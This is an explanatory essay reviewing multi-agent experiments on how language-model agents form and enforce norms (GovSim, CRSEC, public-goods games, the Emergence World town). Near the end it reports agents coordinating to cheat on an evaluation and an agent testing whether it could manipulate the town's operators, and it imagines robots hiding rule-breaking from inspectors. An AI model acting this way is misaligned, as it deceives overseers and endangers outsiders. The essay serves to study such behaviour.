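In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents could set a limit for themselves. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents running on the same model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, they privately decide how much to catch, the program reveals the catches, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity. If fewer than 5 tons are left, fishing ends permanently. Nobody gives the agents a catch limit or fines them for overfishing.

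Five agents sharing a full lake of 100 tons of fish can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons left double to 100. If each takes 12 tons instead, the lake holds 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, when the agents use up what is left. So the agents have to calculate the right limit as well as agree to keep to it.

Two other versions of the game replaced the lake, one with a pasture and the other with a river. The researchers ran each of the three versions five times per model and counted a run as a success if the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o succeeded in 53% of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Most of the other models never succeeded. These models are now old, so their success rates are a poor guide to how current ones would do.

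When the researchers stopped the four most successful models' agents from communicating, overuse rose by about 22%. In the conversations of the more successful models, 54% of messages were negotiation, 45% shared information, and only about 1% fell into the category that included punishment and excuses. The agents therefore kept to limits mostly by discussing them, with hardly any sanctions.

Such an agreement is fragile. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a limit before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The success rate fell from 53% to 33%. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others talked to it about the catch.

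Piatti and colleagues also added a line to each agent's memory, telling it that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. With that line, the resource lasted four months longer on average. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where a person can judge an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it.

However, the line also gave the agents the sustainable amount. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) suggests that agents may fail to cooperate because they cannot predict the long-term consequences of their actions. When the models chose a catch on their own, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. The added line may therefore have worked mainly because the agents no longer had to calculate that amount. Researchers could test this by giving some agents only the amount and others only the question.

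*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses GovSim to study self-governance and cites newer work on elected leaders, reputation and sanctions among language-model agents.

### Campaigning for norms in a café

Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, gave agents a way to store norms and pass them on. Their design, CRSEC, works in four stages:

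1. **Creation and representation.** A few agents, called norm entrepreneurs, write norms that fit their character descriptions. Each record holds the norm's wording, a score for its importance from 1 to 100, whether it describes what people usually do or what they ought to do, and whether it is in force.
2. **Spreading.** An agent that sees behaviour in conflict with its norms can start a conversation about it. Agents also look for norms in what others tell them and in what they observe.
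3. **Evaluation.** Before an agent adopts a norm, its model checks that the norm matches the conversation or observation it came from, has the right label, and neither repeats nor contradicts a norm the agent already holds.
4. **Compliance.** The program adds the agent's norms to the prompt when the agent plans its day, and again when it acts, in case the norms have changed in between.

The check for contradictions favours the norms an agent learned first. A robot that had adopted "keep left" in one warehouse would reject "keep right" in the next, unless its designer also gave it a way to drop old norms.

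In the experiment, ten agents that disagreed about smoking, noise and tipping, including three norm entrepreneurs, spent two simulated days in a café. By the end of each of the five runs, every agent had adopted and was following the norms against smoking indoors and being loud in public. Tipping also became a norm. Half the agents had opposed it, but two of the three entrepreneurs had campaigned for it.

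One agent, Carlos, liked to smoke wherever he pleased. When another agent asked him to stop, he put out his cigarette, but he lit up again 12 minutes later. After a second agent objected, his program stored "no smoking indoors" as a norm. The next day he followed it and reminded another agent to do the same.

This shows that agents can pass on a norm through conversation, but not that they can adopt just any norm this way. The training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models in the experiment, probably contained many statements that smoking indoors is rude, and all three entrepreneurs opposed it. The agents even developed a norm of keeping the environment healthy, which no entrepreneur had introduced. A harder test would have the entrepreneurs promote smoking indoors.

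Thirty people also rated samples of the agents' reasoning at an average of 5.6 out of 7. One of the lowest scores, 5.1, was for picking up norms from observation. Models in *NormGym* later showed a similar weakness.

### Working out which authority counts

A group may have several sources of rules, and members may ignore some of them. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) built an agent that works out which source its group follows. The agent joins a farming village where chieftains announce which of five fruits to harvest. The other villagers follow fixed scripts and criticise anyone who picks the wrong fruit.

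For each action it considers, the agent asks its model whether the villagers would criticise that action and whether each chieftain would. It gives more weight to chieftains whose judgements match the villagers'. Suppose two chieftains start with equal weights, and each wrong prediction halves a chieftain's weight. If one is always right and the other is wrong three times, the second ends up with one eighth of the first's weight, or about 11% of the total.

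In one experiment, the only chieftain called for apples, but the villagers picked another fruit and criticised anyone who picked apples. With five such villagers, the agent with the module almost completely stopped picking apples, while an agent without it kept picking many despite the criticism. In a second experiment, there were several chieftains, and the villagers all followed the same one. The agent with the module picked the fruit that chieftain called for at least 90% of the time, while the other agent often failed to settle on it.

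The first experiment is useful because the villagers' criticism contradicted the announcement. An agent that merely obeyed stated rules would have picked apples. The choice of fruit was also arbitrary, so the agent could not have relied on general knowledge about good behaviour to make it. But the villagers' own harvest matched their criticism, so the agent may have partly imitated them. The experiments used GPT-4, with only three trials of each set-up.

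### Choosing to live with sanctions

The villagers criticised others because they were scripted to. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would give up something of their own to enforce a norm. They adapted a game that economists had run with human players in 2006.

Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens, joins one of two groups, and decides how many tokens to put into its group's common fund. The program multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members. In one group, members can also spend up to 20 extra tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the receiver 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the receiver.

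If all seven agents are in the same group, an agent gets back about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributes, so it gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 20. If each of the other six uses one punishment token on it, it loses 18 tokens, which is more than it gained by free-riding. If nobody spends tokens on sanctions, each agent ends a round with 52 tokens when all contribute everything and 40 when none contribute anything.

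The study compared four ordinary language models with OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table also shows the human participants' results from the original experiment.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Near 0% (final rounds) |
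| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

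Each model had five runs unless the table gives a different number. The ordinary models contributed about 15.4 tokens on average and the reasoning models about 9.5. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation. That conclusion is fair, but the evidence is weaker for the claim in their title that reasoning itself is to blame. All the reasoning models came from one developer, and o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, although the figure for high effort comes from a single run. The researchers ran the games in early 2025, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

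It is also unclear how much the sanctions mattered. Agents chose their own group, so those already inclined to contribute may have preferred the group with sanctions. GPT-4o agents contributed steadily with almost no punishment, though the threat of it may have helped. The o3-mini agents at medium effort always chose the group with sanctions and punished fairly often, but they kept contributing about the same amount, so they seem to have barely responded to punishment.

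Punishment can also leave the group worse off. In the one run with o3-mini at high effort, agents averaged 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Each token spent on punishment removes four tokens from the group in total, so punishment benefits the group only if it raises contributions enough to make up for that loss.

### A virtual town with laws and votes

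The agents in these experiments had one kind of decision to make. Agents in a virtual town that opened in 2026 had far more freedom, including the power to pass laws. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) describes the town's maker, Emergence AI, as an enterprise AI startup, so the results come from a vendor, not an independent laboratory.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town with more than 40 places, where each agent has long-term memories and a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator. Agents need energy to survive and must act to earn it. The rules ban theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software still lets agents punch, intimidate or set fire to things. It blocks some other actions outright. For example, an agent can vote only at the town hall, and it cannot change this by arguing.

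Any agent at the town hall can propose a law, a way to share out resources, or a sanction against another agent. A proposal needs approval from 70% of the eligible agents present. With ten agents voting, any four can block a sanction, so a small group could protect its members.

The company ran five towns for up to about 15 days. Each had ten agents with the same roles and rules, but the agents ran on different models. These are the results in Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*:

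| Model | Crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All the agents died within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town collapsed after about 4 days |
| Mixed | 352 | Seven agents died, and crime levelled off |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime was still rising at the end |

Emergence AI says it ran each set-up several times but does not give the exact number of runs for any model. Its figures come from one "representative" run. The company says the numbers varied between runs while the overall pattern stayed the same, but readers cannot judge how large the variation was without the other runs' figures.

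The crime totals are a poor measure of how law-abiding the agents were. Gemini's agents committed nearly four times as many crimes as Grok's, but over a much longer period, and both groups averaged about 46 crimes a day. GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost none, but they also failed to do what they needed to survive. The neural networks in *NormGym* similarly avoided penalties by standing still.

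The Claude town did better, combining order with survival. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, which Emergence AI itself compares to rubber-stamping. Agents that approve nearly everything may keep good laws, but they might also accept bad ones, which the experiment did not test. The comparison with the other towns is also uneven, because Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini are their developers' lighter models.

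#### Why the mixed town matters

Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but turned to theft and intimidation in the mixed town. Emergence AI suggests that agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers, and that safety is therefore a property of the whole group. It says its findings are not causal claims about the models.

The Claude agents may instead have been retaliating against agents that stole from them, or stealing because they were running out of energy. To tell which, researchers could put Claude agents among scripted thieves in a town with plenty of energy, and among honest agents in a town with very little. If they stole only in the first town, the other agents' behaviour would be the likelier cause, and if they stole only in the second, scarcity would be. Akkil and colleagues have released their prompts and logs, so others can also check which agents stole first.

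Under either explanation, a warehouse robot that follows every rule in a test with copies of itself may behave differently among competitors' robots. The operator should therefore test robots in mixed groups, including some with robots that break the rules.

### Training, wording or sanctions

When a group of agents behaves well, the cause may be what their models learned in training, how the prompt describes the situation, or how other agents respond to violations. Many experiments don't separate these causes.

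To rule out training data as the source of a norm, researchers need to test norms that a model could not already know. The café experiment does not rule it out, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that models may already hold norms from human text. The arbitrary rules in *NormGym* are a much better test, and models there often failed unless they were told the norm. Training data can also encourage selfishness. Some agents in the public-goods game justified free-riding with arguments from game theory, which they may have learned from textbooks on the same game.

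Wording is easier to test because researchers can change it without changing anything else. One extra line made GovSim's resources last months longer. But when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold the public-goods game as a story, Llama 3.3 70B still largely cooperated and o1-mini still largely defected. In the earlier market experiment, a written ban on collusion had little overall effect. Wording may matter more when it gives agents information they lack than when they know the rule but gain by breaking it.

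Enforced rules reduced collusion in that market, but the sellers who faced fines also received regular feedback. The farming village experiment isolates social pressure somewhat better, because the agent had to choose between an announced rule and the behaviour its peers approved of. Neither experiment fully separates the effect of sanctions from that of information or example.

A warehouse operator could run a cleaner test by warning half the robots that entering the bay brings a fine, telling the other half nothing, and collecting fines from half of each group. The test should take place in a simulator or an empty bay. If robots that were warned but are never fined keep complying, the announcement is enough to keep them out. If they gradually start to cut through, they are responding to the fines. Robots that were not warned but stop entering after a fine have learned from the sanction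 itself.

### Norms among agents and norms owed to outsiders

Agents that cooperate well with each other can still harm others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, found many agents coordinating to cheat on an evaluation set by OpenAI.

Norms among agents govern how members of a group treat each other, such as by taking turns in the aisle, while norms owed to outsiders protect people or systems outside the group, such as the workers in the loading bay. The two can conflict. Suppose the robots agree to use the shortcut through the bay, warn each other when an inspector is near, and refuse to give way to any robot that reports them. They would then be enforcing a shared norm that endangers the workers.

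Most of the experiments above measure only norms among agents. GovSim measures how much the five agents catch and how equally they share it, and nobody else depends on the lake. The public-goods game also counts only the players' tokens. The sellers who divided a market were also cooperating with each other, but at their customers' expense.

Emergence AI reports that one agent in the virtual town, Mira, tested whether its billboard posts could manipulate the people who ran the town. A count of crimes between agents would not include this, because those people were outsiders.

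Learning norms from peers can even make the problem worse. The agent in the farming village learned to ignore a chieftain whom nobody followed. In the warehouse, a new robot using the same method would learn to ignore the operator's order to stay out of the bay once the other robots ignored it. The designer could prevent this by fixing the weight of the operator's safety rules so that criticism from other robots cannot lower it.

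Workers also cannot count on robots to punish each other for entering the bay, because the robots gain from the shortcut and the workers bear the risk. The robots can reasonably vote on who goes first in the aisle, since they are the ones who wait. They should not be able to vote away the ban on entering the bay, and the operator should enforce that ban with its own sensors and gates.
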